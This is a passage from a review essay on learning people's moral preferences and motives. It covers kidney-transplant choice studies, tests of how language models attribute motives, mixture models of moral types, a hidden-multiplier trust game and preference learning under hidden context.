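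Self-reports also have problems. Many interviewees confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy, so a score may reflect what a person thinks should count rather than what they actually considered. Most preferred to think of their decisions as weighing features, but could say only which features mattered more when interviewers asked for the weights. If a questionnaire asks them for a number, they may make one up on the spot.

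When a person's account of what matters to them agrees with the weights inferred from their choices, a researcher has somewhat more reason to trust both. But even if both indicate that a patient's drinking matters to the person choosing, they don't show why it matters.

### What a choice leaves out

The interviewers asked all 20 participants to choose between a patient who had a dependant and would gain 10 years and one who had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve chose the patient with the dependant. One of them reasoned that a child might be nearly grown up after ten more years with their parent. Another thought the two patients' advantages cancelled out, and chose the same patient because that patient had waited longer. Both participants' answers would look the same in a data set that recorded only choices.

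A single feature can also stand for several concerns. Some interviewees saw years on the waiting list as a sign of how urgently a patient needed the kidney. Some thought about how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it was fair to serve people in order. All three concerns would give waiting time a positive weight. But if a patient had waited nine years and was still fairly well, someone who cared about urgency might move them down the list, while someone who cared about fairness would leave them where they were.

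Half of the interviewees also used features in ways that a fixed weight per unit can't describe. Some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients survive 5 to 10 years on dialysis on average. One considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many, because losing a parent seemed terrible for a child however many siblings the child had.

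In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) looked for rules like these in Boerstler and colleagues' data. Their model first transforms each feature, for instance by reducing the number of dependants to "none" or "some", and then combines the results. In the model fitted to one participant's choices, the difference between no dependants and one mattered much more than the difference between one and two, and years of life counted only for patients without dependants. A model with fixed weights captured neither pattern but still predicted 76% of this participant's choices, compared with 78% for the new model. Across all participants, both kinds of model predicted about 90% of choices.

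Nobody can check which model is closer to how a real participant decided, so the researchers also simulated a person whose rules they knew. This person gave a patient one point for gaining more years than the other patient, one for having any dependants and one for having waited more than six years, with some random variation. The new model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76% of the choices. The model with fixed weights did not recover the thresholds but still predicted 74%. A model can therefore misdescribe a person's reasoning and be only two percentage points less accurate, a difference researchers could easily overlook or put down to chance.

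People also fill in facts that the profile leaves out. Several interviewees wanted to know more about the patients and said this information might change their decisions. Keswani and colleagues point out that someone who makes different assumptions at different times can give inconsistent answers. In the larger study, the profiles described the patient's drinking *before diagnosis*. A participant might assume on Monday that the patient had since stopped and on Thursday that the patient had not, so their answer could change even though their values and the information on the screen stayed the same.

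Forced choices also hide hesitation. The interviewee who thought about the child growing up added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish this kind of conflict from indifference. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 people may be torn, while someone choosing between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag probably doesn't care. Both might answer at random, and the Bradley-Terry model would then describe both with a sum near 0.

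In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a learner often needed far fewer questions when people could say they were undecided. But this option would not help with priorities that concern the whole list. Someone might agree that a drinker should wait behind each individual patient, yet object to a list on which no drinker ever gets a kidney. Whether they would put this drinker first depends on what happens to all the other patients, which a question about two patients doesn't mention. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot reveal the most strongly interdependent priorities of this kind, even if the learner allows for the possibility that they exist.

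### Learning, fatigue or noise

If a person's choices change over time, an AI system meant to follow their values has to follow some choices and disregard others. Keswani and colleagues argue that it should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes caused by fatigue or lapses of attention. The two kinds of change are hard to tell apart in their own data.

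The two groups with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they thought, since people often start with a complicated approach to an unfamiliar choice and simplify it as their preferences take shape. In that case, the later answers are the better guide to their views. But they may also have grown tired and looked only at that feature, which would make the earlier answers the better guide.

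Suppose the speaker gives drinking a lot of weight in the first session and almost none by the fourth. They may have concluded that addiction is an illness and that nobody should lose a kidney over it. Or they may be scanning each profile for years of life so that they can finish sooner. The revealed weight on drinking would fall in both cases. The attention checks would not catch this scanning, because the wrong patient in each check stood to gain no years of life.

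Two days should be enough to recover from a 22-minute session, so boredom with the task seems more likely than mental exhaustion. A researcher could test for boredom by paying some participants to take more care in the last session. If they went back to using more features, their earlier, simpler choices probably did not reflect a considered view.

The people with unstable answers are just as hard to interpret. They used many features throughout, perhaps because they had not yet formed a settled view, or because they thought a decision about someone's life should be considered afresh each time. Those whose weights also shifted answered faster than those whose weights stayed stable, which fits careless clicking better than careful thought, although people can answer quickly without being careless.

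Keswani and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, because the data don't include people's reasons for changing their minds. They recommend asking people for their reasoning. In the interviews, two participants were asked to explain their view on whether dependants should count, and changed it as they did so. An interviewer can hear the new consideration come up, whereas a record of choices would show only an inconsistency.

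A system could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. But in choice blindness experiments, people often defend answers they mistakenly believe they gave, so it might be safer to ask for a new verdict and the reasons for it before showing them their earlier answers.

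## How well language models infer reasons and motives from text

If people explain their choices, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, an AI system has to make sense of what they say. Language models seem well suited to this, since they can suggest a motive for almost any remark. It is harder to establish whether they suggest the right one, because researchers have mostly tested other abilities. A model might be able to:

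- match people's verdicts, for instance by agreeing with most people about whether drinkers should wait longer for a kidney
- match people's reasons, by citing survival, fault and so on about as often as people do
- identify what moved a particular speaker to make a claim.

Suppose 60% of the people who put drinkers last do so because of survival and 40% because of fault. A model could reproduce those percentages exactly and still be no better at identifying an individual speaker's reason than if it always guessed survival.

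### The same verdict for different reasons

Early tests looked mainly at verdicts. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put each of 62 moral dilemmas from psychology papers to 25 people, then checked whether models' answers fell in the same category as the people's (yes, no or split). GPT-4 did best, but matched on only 42% of the dilemmas. Answering "split" every time would have scored 47%, because people were divided on 29 of the 62. The models and the people also gave quite different weights to the factors the psychologists had varied, such as whether a harm was a means or a side effect.

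More recent models match people's verdicts much more often, at least on questions with two possible answers. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) chose 500 short items from ETHICS, a set of moral test questions. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89% of items, and the best of four smaller open models matched it on 86%.

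For three of the five types of question, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In one item, they judged whether "No because I stole this car" is a reasonable excuse for not paying cash at a toll booth. All three annotators and all seven models rejected it. Two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while both groups of models chose "morally wrong" more than half the time.

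People also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle when they judged excuses, while the models cited it much less and gave more weight to harm, respect and justice. Someone might want a patient who drinks to wait for treatment because the patient broke a promise to the clinic to stop drinking. A model with this tendency could record the objection as one about harm and miss the broken promise.

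But people often choose different principles from each other too. Machidon and colleagues measured this with

overlap = (number of principles both chose) / (number of principles either chose)

If one annotator picks harm and honesty and another picks harm and respect, they share one of the three principles chosen, so the overlap is 1/3. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. For excuses, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. So a model's choice of principles differs from a person's only slightly more than another person's would. The bigger difference is that the models tend to err in the same direction. The three leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69 on everyday wrongs, so their answers vary less than those of three people would.

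Agreement on verdicts also did not reliably predict agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the majority verdict almost equally often, but Gemini's mix of reasons differed considerably more from the annotators'. The study used five annotators with a broadly Central European background and one way of prompting the models. Machidon and colleagues stress that the reasons a model selects are not evidence of what produced its verdict.

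*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the verdicts that people and models gave on detailed real-life dilemmas, and the values they expressed. Models matched people when most people agreed, but did not capture the range of opinion when people were divided. They mostly drew on values that people also mentioned, but relied heavily on a few of them. Prompting the models to consider a wider range of values substantially reduced the gap. Without such a prompt, a model asked why people disagree about the transplant list might well leave out some of the less common reasons.

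### The physician who reported a colleague

A language model may agree with people about someone's character but disagree with them about what that person wanted. Wu and Dreher (2026) tested this in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, using a story and human data from an earlier study. In the story, Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills an insurer for services that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

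Each participant read one version and rated Bauer on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty. They also rated 12 statements about what Bauer wanted on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements covered duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility (wanting to harm others, humiliate them or make them look bad). One sample of 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team, while another of 742 read that they had heard about it some time later.

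Wu and Dreher gave the same questions to five models, 200 times for each combination of ending and sample. Each time, they prompted the model to answer as a person of a specified age, gender and student status.

Most of the models broadly matched people's verdicts. They rated Bauer more highly for reporting the fraud, especially to the hospital or the authorities. The table shows how much higher Bauer's average ratings were for reporting the fraud than for staying silent, in the version that the smaller sample read.

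| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +2.61 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +3.93 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +3.52 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −3.07 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | +0.49 | −0.20 | −0.38 | +0.26 |

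People rated Bauer's desire to help others about the same whether Bauer reported the fraud or stayed silent (a difference of −0.01 points), but every model rated it higher when Bauer reported the fraud, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Reporting raised people's ratings of hostility by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings changed by −0.38 to +0.49 points.

The rise in people's hostility ratings came mostly from the newspaper version. The average rating was 2.06 when Bauer stayed silent, 1.98 when Bauer reported to the hospital, 2.50 for a report to the authorities and 3.68 for a report to the newspaper. Gemini's ratings were lower but followed a similar pattern, rising from 1.06 for silence to 2.18 for the newspaper. DeepSeek's hardly changed, at 1.38 for silence and 1.32 for the newspaper.

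Hostility ratings were also less closely related to character ratings in the models than in people. Wu and Dreher estimated how character ratings varied with each motive, holding constant the other motives, what Bauer did and which sample's version the respondent read. People who rated Bauer's hostility one point higher tended to rate Bauer's character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. For most of the models, the difference was between 0.07 points lower and 0.01 points higher. The relationship was significantly weaker than in people for four of the five models, and the difference for Gemini fell just short of significance (p = 0.051).

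The finding that motive and character ratings are more weakly linked in models than in humans is less secure than the differences in average ratings. Respondents rated motives and character together, so a correlation doesn't show that they inferred a motive first and then used it to judge character. The models' ratings also bunched near the ends of the scale. DeepSeek's average hostility rating for a report to the hospital was 1.09, barely above the minimum, and with so little variation it is hard to see how character ratings vary with hostility. When Wu and Dreher repeatedly cut the model samples to the size of the human ones, the weaker link was significant in over 99% of the repetitions for DeepSeek and gpt-oss, but only 75% for Llama and 59% for GPT-4o.

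The study used a single story, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested, but a follow-up suggests the pattern has persisted. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave the story to Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When Bauer reported the fraud, all four models rated Bauer as more eager to help, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The gap in hostility ranged from 0.08 to 1.71 points, depending on the model and where Bauer reported the fraud.

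### Why the models reported so little hostility

A questionnaire that lists hostility as a possible motive may prompt respondents to consider it, so Wu and Shi also looked at free-text answers from people and a model. In the earlier research, 201 people had explained why an insurance employee either reported colleagues who misled customers or kept quiet about them. Depending on what the employee did, 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, mentioned such a wish in 0 to 1% of its answers.

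The model could produce this explanation when the text supported it. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, 55 to 93% of the model's answers mentioned hostility. When they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, the figure stayed at 7% or less.

In terms of Bayes' rule, Gemma behaves as if hostility has a very low prior probability that strong evidence can raise. Suppose someone wants drinkers to wait longer for a kidney because their ex-husband, whom they hate, drinks and needs one. If they don't mention him, a model like this would probably attribute the claim to fairness or concern for other patients. That would be a better guess than hostility for most speakers, but it would be wrong about this one.

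Another possibility is that Gemma did detect hostility in the original story but had learned during training not to say so. Wu and Shi tested this by examining the model's internal numbers just before it answered. They wrote 70 everyday stories in four versions, each stating a different motive, and used them to train *linear probes*, simple classifiers that detect a pattern associated with each motive. They put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on the same scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing one. These are the results when Bauer reported the fraud to the hospital.

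| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Helping others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Hostility | 0.10 | −0.02 |

For self-interest and hostility, the differences between the two columns could easily be due to chance, so Wu and Shi found no sign that the model detected these motives without reporting them. For duty and helping, the ratings were well above what the probes detected. Developers might correct those inflated ratings by adjusting the model's output, but this would not help with hostility if the model barely represents it. The probes could have missed it, though, because they detect only one kind of pattern. Wu and Shi also probed only one small model, so the explanation may not hold for the Claude models.

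### Working out what a remark implies

People often express a moral view without stating it. Linguists call the process of working out what someone means from their words and the context *pragmatic inference*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this in four steps:

1. Identify the action that the remark mentions.
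2. Work out the likely consequences of the action.
3. Decide which moral values the action upholds or violates, from a list of care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.
4. Decide whether the remark is positive, negative or neutral about the action.

For example, a remark might tell someone to brush their teeth with laundry detergent. Doing so would injure them, which violates the moral principle of care. Because the remark recommends it, the model should infer that the remark is morally unacceptable.

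Liu and colleagues used a collection of prompts and replies in which human annotators had labelled the values involved and said whether they agreed with the reply. The researchers kept only the 26% of examples on which all the annotators agreed with one another. A larger model, DeepSeek, wrote out the steps for each training example and explained how each led to the next. The researchers then trained three models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on these explanations and tested how well they could predict whether annotators would agree with a reply, disagree or be neutral.

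| What the models learned from | Accuracy across models and amounts of training data |
|---|---|
| The annotators' verdicts alone | 15–50% |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 63–67% |
| The four steps | 69–77% |

Random guessing would score about 33%, so some models that learned from verdicts alone did worse than chance. Their training may have failed, which makes general step-by-step reasoning the fairer comparison. The gain was larger when the models had to name the values behind a short moral rule, such as "murder is wrong". Average accuracy was 63 to 85% with the first three steps, compared with 48 to 57% with general reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not test how much each step contributed.

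DeepSeek wrote the training explanations after being given the correct verdicts and told to explain why they were correct, much like a person defending a judgment they have already made. The explanations still helped the smaller models predict verdicts, but they are not a record of how the annotators reached their verdicts.

The method also can't distinguish speakers who use the same words. If someone says drinkers should go to the back of the queue, the action is moving them back, and one consequence is that some will die waiting. The remark expresses approval of this, perhaps on grounds of fairness. The steps would be the same whether the speaker was thinking about fault, felt disgusted or was repeating what friends say.

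### What would count as a right answer

Dr Bauer is fictional and the story doesn't include Bauer's motive, so there is no correct answer to compare the ratings with. The models were more charitable than the people, who may have been too suspicious. Observers often misjudge motives, especially those of their opponents, and a model that matched their judgments perfectly would make the same mistakes.

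Testing whether a model can identify what motivated a speaker requires *ground truth*, meaning correct answers that don't depend on observers' opinions. One option is to ask the speaker. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) cites earlier research comparing the sarcasm writers said they intended with the sarcasm readers perceived. Writers usually know whether they were being sarcastic, but they may be much less reliable about whether disgust or a wish to look good led them to make a moral claim.

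Researchers can also decide on the answer first and write the text to fit it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) uses made-up examples with a known communicative intent, and Wu and Shi wrote stories this way for their probes. Four of the five language models they used to check the stories identified the intended motive at least 99.6% of the time, and human volunteers did so 98% of the time. But these stories state the motive outright, which people seldom do when they want to embarrass a rival. Doing well on such texts therefore shows only that a model can recognise a stated motive.

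A speaker's incentives are easier to establish than their motives, but even identifying every incentive would not show whether the speaker was sincere. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether models consider what a source stands to gain when evaluating its claims, for instance in a sales pitch. They concluded that models have a basic sensitivity to motives but need to improve before they can apply it in new real-world settings.

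Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, came closer to testing whether models can infer motives, though with games rather than moral claims. Models had to predict the moves of players with motives such as greed or risk aversion. The best models were nearly as accurate as people in one game, but didn't improve over repeated rounds. Unlike people, they also failed to recognise a player's motives and use them to predict what the same player would do in a different game.

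Persuading someone doesn't require reading their motives. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a game in which o3, an older OpenAI model, tried to change people's decisions. In some games it could see what the other person knew and wanted, and in others it had to find out. It succeeded in 51% of the games where this information was hidden, and did not do significantly better when the information was visible. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of games with the information hidden and 35% with it visible.

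A limited search found no 2026 study that gave people a motive, collected the moral claims they then made, and tested whether a language model could identify the motive. Researchers could run such a study by adapting the typing experiment by DeScioli and colleagues. They could randomly assign people to be Typists or Checkers, ask each person to write a paragraph about the fairest way to split the money, and remove anything that revealed the writer's role.

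Suppose 70 out of 100 Typists argued for payment by work, compared with 40 out of 100 Checkers. If being a Typist never turned anyone against that rule, then, chance aside, about 40 of the 70 Typists would have argued for it in either role, and about 30 did so because they were Typists. A model could read the 70 Typists' paragraphs and estimate how likely each writer was to have made the same argument as a Checker. Its estimates should average about 57% (40 / 70). The average would be far too high if the model attributed every argument to principle, and far too low if it attributed every argument to self-interest.

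A model could pass this test by answering 57% every time. To find out whether it could tell the writers apart, the researchers would need each person's opinion from before they had a role. The model should give lower estimates for people who switched to favoring payment by work after becoming Typists. Some people would change their minds anyway, so the researchers would also need a comparison group with no money at stake.

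## Sorting people into subtypes and modelling individuals

One paragraph about how to split money, or a few choices about kidneys, gives little evidence about a person. An AI system can infer more if it also has answers from thousands of other people, because it can find those who answer as this person does and apply what it has learned about them. For a moral claim, this helps only if those people also reach their judgments in the same way as this person.

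A *subtype* is a group of people who reach their judgments in a similar way. Researchers infer subtypes from people's responses, whereas demographic groups are defined by facts such as age or nationality. People who put drinkers last because they think drinkers are less likely to survive might form one subtype, and people who do so because they consider drinkers at fault might form another. Subtypes need not match demographic groups, so a retired surgeon and a student could belong to the same one.

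Subtypes also differ from traits. The weight someone gives to fault can take any value, and if people are spread evenly across the range, any line between "high" and "low" is arbitrary. Types make more sense if people cluster around certain values or follow different rules.

A person can also be torn between survival and fault, and answer one way today and the other way tomorrow. A hundred such people could produce the same averages as 50 people who always decide by survival and 50 who always decide by fault. Researchers can distinguish the two populations only if the same people answer several times.

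### The mixture model

Statisticians describe a population of types with a *mixture model*. Each type makes up some share of the population and has its own probability of giving each answer. The probability that a person belongs to type *k* follows from Bayes' rule, with types taking the place of explanations:

*P*(type *k* | answers) = share of *k* × *P*(answers | type *k*) / total

The usual version assumes that a person's answers are independent once we know their type, so we can multiply the probabilities of the separate answers.

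Suppose that 60% of people belong to a survival type and 40% to a fault type. The table gives invented probabilities that each type would put a drinker behind a non-drinker.

| Case | Survival type | Fault type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drinking destroyed the kidneys, but both patients would live equally long | 20% | 90% |
| 2. An inherited disease destroyed the kidneys, but the drinker would die sooner | 90% | 30% |
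| 3. Drinking destroyed the kidneys, and the drinker would die sooner | 90% | 90% |

Someone puts the drinker last in cases 1 and 3 but not in case 2. The product for the survival type is 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0108, and for the fault type it is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.2268. The person therefore has a 95% probability of being the fault type. Case 3 doesn't affect this result because both types are equally likely to put the drinker last in that case.

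The 95% measures how sure the investigator is of the person's type, not how much of the person's thinking is about fault. The model assumes that each person has a single type, so if someone is torn between types, it will favour whichever one their answers happen to resemble. A more flexible version lets people switch type from one question to the next, but it needs more answers from each person.

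### Finding the types and their members together

In practice, researchers start without the table or the shares. They could work out each type's answers if they knew who belonged to it, and who belonged to it if they knew its answers. The *expectation–maximisation algorithm* gets round this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose a number of types, and guess each one's share and answer probabilities.
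2. Use the formula above to calculate each person's probability of belonging to each type.
3. Re-estimate the shares and answer probabilities, counting each person towards a type in proportion to their probability of belonging to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that step 2 gives three people probabilities of 95%, 50% and 5% of belonging to the fault type, and that only the first and third put the drinker last in case 1. In step 3, the new probability that someone of the fault type gives that answer is (0.95 + 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.05), or 67%. The type's new share of the population is (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.05) / 3, or 50%.

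Repeating the steps never makes the observed answers less probable, but the algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so researchers run it from several starting points. It produces patterns of answers, which researchers then have to name. They might well label the group in the right-hand column of the table "fault", although that group would also include anyone who merely repeats what their friends say about fault.

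### A trust game with a hidden multiplier

*The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (van Baar, Chang and Sanfey, 2019) describes an experiment designed to separate two motives that usually lead to the same choice. In a brain scanner, 57 Dutch students played 80 rounds of a game. In each round, an anonymous Investor with 10 tokens sent some of them to the student, the Trustee. The experimenters multiplied these tokens, and the Trustee chose how many to return.

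Investors believed the multiplier was always 4. It was actually 4 in half the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 6 in a quarter, and only the Trustee knew this. A *guilt-averse* Trustee wants to avoid disappointing the Investor, and so returns what the Investor expects, which the researchers took to be half of what the Investor thinks the Trustee received. An *inequity-averse* Trustee wants both players to end up with the same amount.

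If the Investor sends all 10 tokens, they expect 20 back, which is half of 40, whatever the real multiplier is. An even split means the Trustee returns half of what they actually received. This gives the following returns.

| Multiplier | Trustee receives | Guilt-averse | Inequity-averse | Opportunist | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
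| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |

When the multiplier is 4, guilt aversion and inequity aversion lead to the same choice. When it is 2, the guilt-averse Trustee gives up everything, while the inequity-averse one keeps half. The *moral opportunist* follows whichever of the two rules costs less.

Van Baar and colleagues put these motives into one formula for how much a Trustee likes each possible return:

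score = *Θ* × (share kept) − (1 − *Θ*) × min(guilt + *Φ*, inequity − *Φ*)

Guilt is the squared gap between the expected and the actual return, as a fraction of what the Investor thinks the Trustee received. Inequity is the squared distance between one half and the Trustee's share of both players' tokens. The number *Θ* measures greed. Because of the "min", only the smaller of the two moral terms counts, so someone with *Φ* near 0 is an opportunist. A person with a negative *Φ* leans towards guilt aversion, and one with a positive *Φ* leans towards inequity aversion.

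The researchers classified 24 participants as inequity-averse, 21 as opportunists, 7 as greedy and 5 as guilt-averse. When they fitted the formula to four fifths of a person's rounds and predicted the rest, it accounted for 86% of the variation on average. The full formula also did better than inequity aversion alone by 11 points, guilt aversion alone by 82 and greed alone by 229 on AIC, a measure that penalises extra adjustable numbers. The margins were similar among 102 new participants.

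The scans added evidence about how participants made their choices. In rounds with a multiplier of 4, participants with similar values of *Θ* and *Φ* had more similar brain activity in 27 of 200 regions. The researchers assume that guilt-averse, inequity-averse and opportunistic people behave identically in these rounds, but by their own formula this is exactly true only when the Investor sends everything. If the Investor sends 4 tokens and keeps 6, the Trustee receives 16. A guilt-averse Trustee returns 8, while an inequity-averse one returns 5, so that each player has 11. The three groups' actual returns did not differ significantly (p = 0.084), but with only five guilt-averse people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

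The opportunists' brain activity also seemed to change with the rule they were following. For 19 of the 21, it was closer to the guilt-averse group's with a multiplier of 6 and closer to the inequity-averse group's with a multiplier of 2. But in those rounds opportunists also returned about as much as the group they resembled, so the similarity could partly reflect the amount they returned rather than their motive.

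### Are there really four types?

The number of types came from the researchers' method. They simulated 10,201 players with evenly spaced values of *Θ* and *Φ*, had a program sort the simulations into four clusters, and gave each participant the label of the nearest simulated player. The method would have produced four types even if every participant had been greedy. Each participant got a label with no probability attached, so this is not a mixture model.

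Many participants were close to a boundary between types. Drawing boundaries produces groups whether or not people cluster, as with the median splits used to form the four stability groups in the kidney study. The AIC results support a formula that lets *Θ* and *Φ* differ between people, but they are not evidence that people fall into four distinct types.

People can also change type. In a follow-up, *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*, van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) had 102 students play two versions of the game in one session. One version used the original multipliers, and the other used 4, 6 and 8 while Investors believed the multiplier was always 6. Between the two versions, people's values of *Θ* correlated at 0.95 and their values of *Φ* at 0.66, and 74 of the 102 students kept the same type.

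Within a session, 27% of people changed type. Some of them may have thought the same way throughout and crossed a boundary only because the boundaries shift a little with the multipliers. About 40% of people were inequity-averse and 40% were opportunists across samples, but these stable shares don't show that individuals kept their type, because equal numbers could have moved in each direction. The researchers did not retest anyone weeks later or in a different task.

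Participants reported how they had decided by dividing 100 points among possible strategies. Inequity-averse people gave more points to an even split than any other type did, and greedy people gave more to keeping the tokens. Guilt-averse people gave the most to the Investor's expectations, but not significantly more than opportunists did (p = 0.16). This analysis excluded people who had changed type, so the reports may match the types less well in general.

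Even a label that predicts someone's choices well can misdescribe their reasons. "Moral opportunist" suggests a person looking for whichever excuse lets them keep the most money. But the same returns of 10, 20 and 20 would come from a person who sincerely believes that a Trustee should meet the Investor's expectations and never owes more than half. The game can't distinguish these two people, though most of us would judge them very differently.

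### When one model has to fit everyone

Developers often train AI systems on comparisons from many people, each of whom picks the better of two answers. They fit a single scoring formula, usually the Bradley-Terry model, to all the comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when people's choices also depend on *hidden context*, which is anything that affects those choices but is missing from the model's input. Examples include the type a person belongs to and a passing mood.

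In the transplant example, one type of person would put the drinker last in case 1 only 20% of the time, and the other type would do so 90% of the time. A single model would predict a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 48%, which describes a hesitant person who belongs to neither type.

Pooling also loses the strength of people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the single model ranks options by a voting rule called the *Borda count*:

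Borda count of *a* = average, over the options *b*, of the probability that people prefer *a* to *b*

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 20 points. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points per user. But only 20% of users would prefer an answer that includes the information, so a chatbot trained on their comparisons would leave it out.

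A better fitting method can't always fix this. The researchers prove that when context is hidden, no number of comparisons is sometimes enough even to rank the options by average benefit. A comparison shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. In decisions about the transplant list, someone who thinks punishing addiction is a grave injustice would count the same as someone who leans slightly the other way. The Borda count can also give people a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

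The researchers' remedy is to estimate a whole range of scores for each option instead of one. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting the answers. They summarise this with

*r*² = (variance of the options' average scores) / (that variance + average variance within an option)

An *r*² near 1 means that the options explain almost all of the variation. The researchers tested the measure on comparisons of chatbot responses, in which raters had judged some pairs by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless. With one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness ones. When the two sets were combined without labels, it was only 0.53, which showed that the raters were using different standards.

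Using the range of scores can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response to 25% of prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safeguards. Ranking responses by the low end of their range instead cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

However, a wide range could come from two types of people with firm views or from one group of people who keep changing their minds, so it does not show who disagrees with whom.

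### A number or a description for each person

To keep people apart, a system can give each person *i* a *latent variable* *z*ᵢ, a number or set of numbers that it estimates from that person's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

*P*(person *i* prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*u*(*a*, *z*ᵢ) − *u*(*b*, *z*ᵢ)]))

Here *u* is a scoring function that everyone shares. If *z* can take only a few values, people with the same value form a type. If it can take any value, it works like a trait, such as how much weight someone gives to fault. Because *u* is learned from everybody's answers, the system may need only a few answers from a new person to estimate their *z*. But *z* will reflect anything that helps predict choices, including a habit of clicking on the left-hand option, and the method provides no interpretation of *z*.

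A written description of a person's values is easier to inspect. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to read some of a person's past ratings and write a *value profile*, a short account of the values that would explain them. A second model then used the profile to predict that person's other ratings.

They measured how useful the profile was by how much it reduced the second model's prediction error. Suppose the average error is 1.00 when the model is given no information about the person, 0.80 when it is given the past ratings themselves, and 0.86 when it is given only the profile. The profile has then kept 0.14 / 0.20, or 70%, of the usable information in the ratings. On the four larger of the six data sets, the real profiles kept more than 70%. The profiles also held more usable information than demographics on every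 data set that included demographics, except a survey of political opinions in which party affiliation was a strong clue.

The profiles also gave Sorensen and colleagues a way to find types among people who had rated different things:

1. Take 100 of the profiles as candidates.
2. Calculate how well each candidate predicts each person's known ratings.
3. Choose the two, four or eight candidates that give the lowest total error when every person gets the one that suits them best.
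4. Assign each new person to the chosen profile that best predicts their known ratings.

Like the expectation–maximisation algorithm, this method identifies types and their members together, but it assigns each person to exactly one type. Two types kept 60% of the usable information for ratings of toxic language and 51% for the opinion survey. With eight types, predictions on both data sets were about as good as with a separate profile for each person.

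Types were much less informative for moral judgments and hate speech. The researchers say they can't fully tell whether their method missed the right groups or the disagreements are too varied to sort. The moral data are also unusual because each "rater" has a known value, and there are about 4,000 different values. The result gives little evidence about how many moral types there are among real people.

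Adding more types generally improved predictions, so a natural number of types can't be identified from accuracy alone. Someone has to decide when another type is no longer worth adding.

A profile can fit all of a person's choices and still give the wrong reasons for them. The speakers discussed earlier always chose a non-drinker with 12 years to gain over a drinker with 8. A language model could write that such a person wants to save as many years of life as possible, or believes in taking responsibility, and either profile would fit every choice. People can at least read their profile and object to it, which they can't do with a row of numbers. Their approval would be weaker evidence than their objection, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily defended answers that had been reversed.

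### Simulating a population and simulating a person

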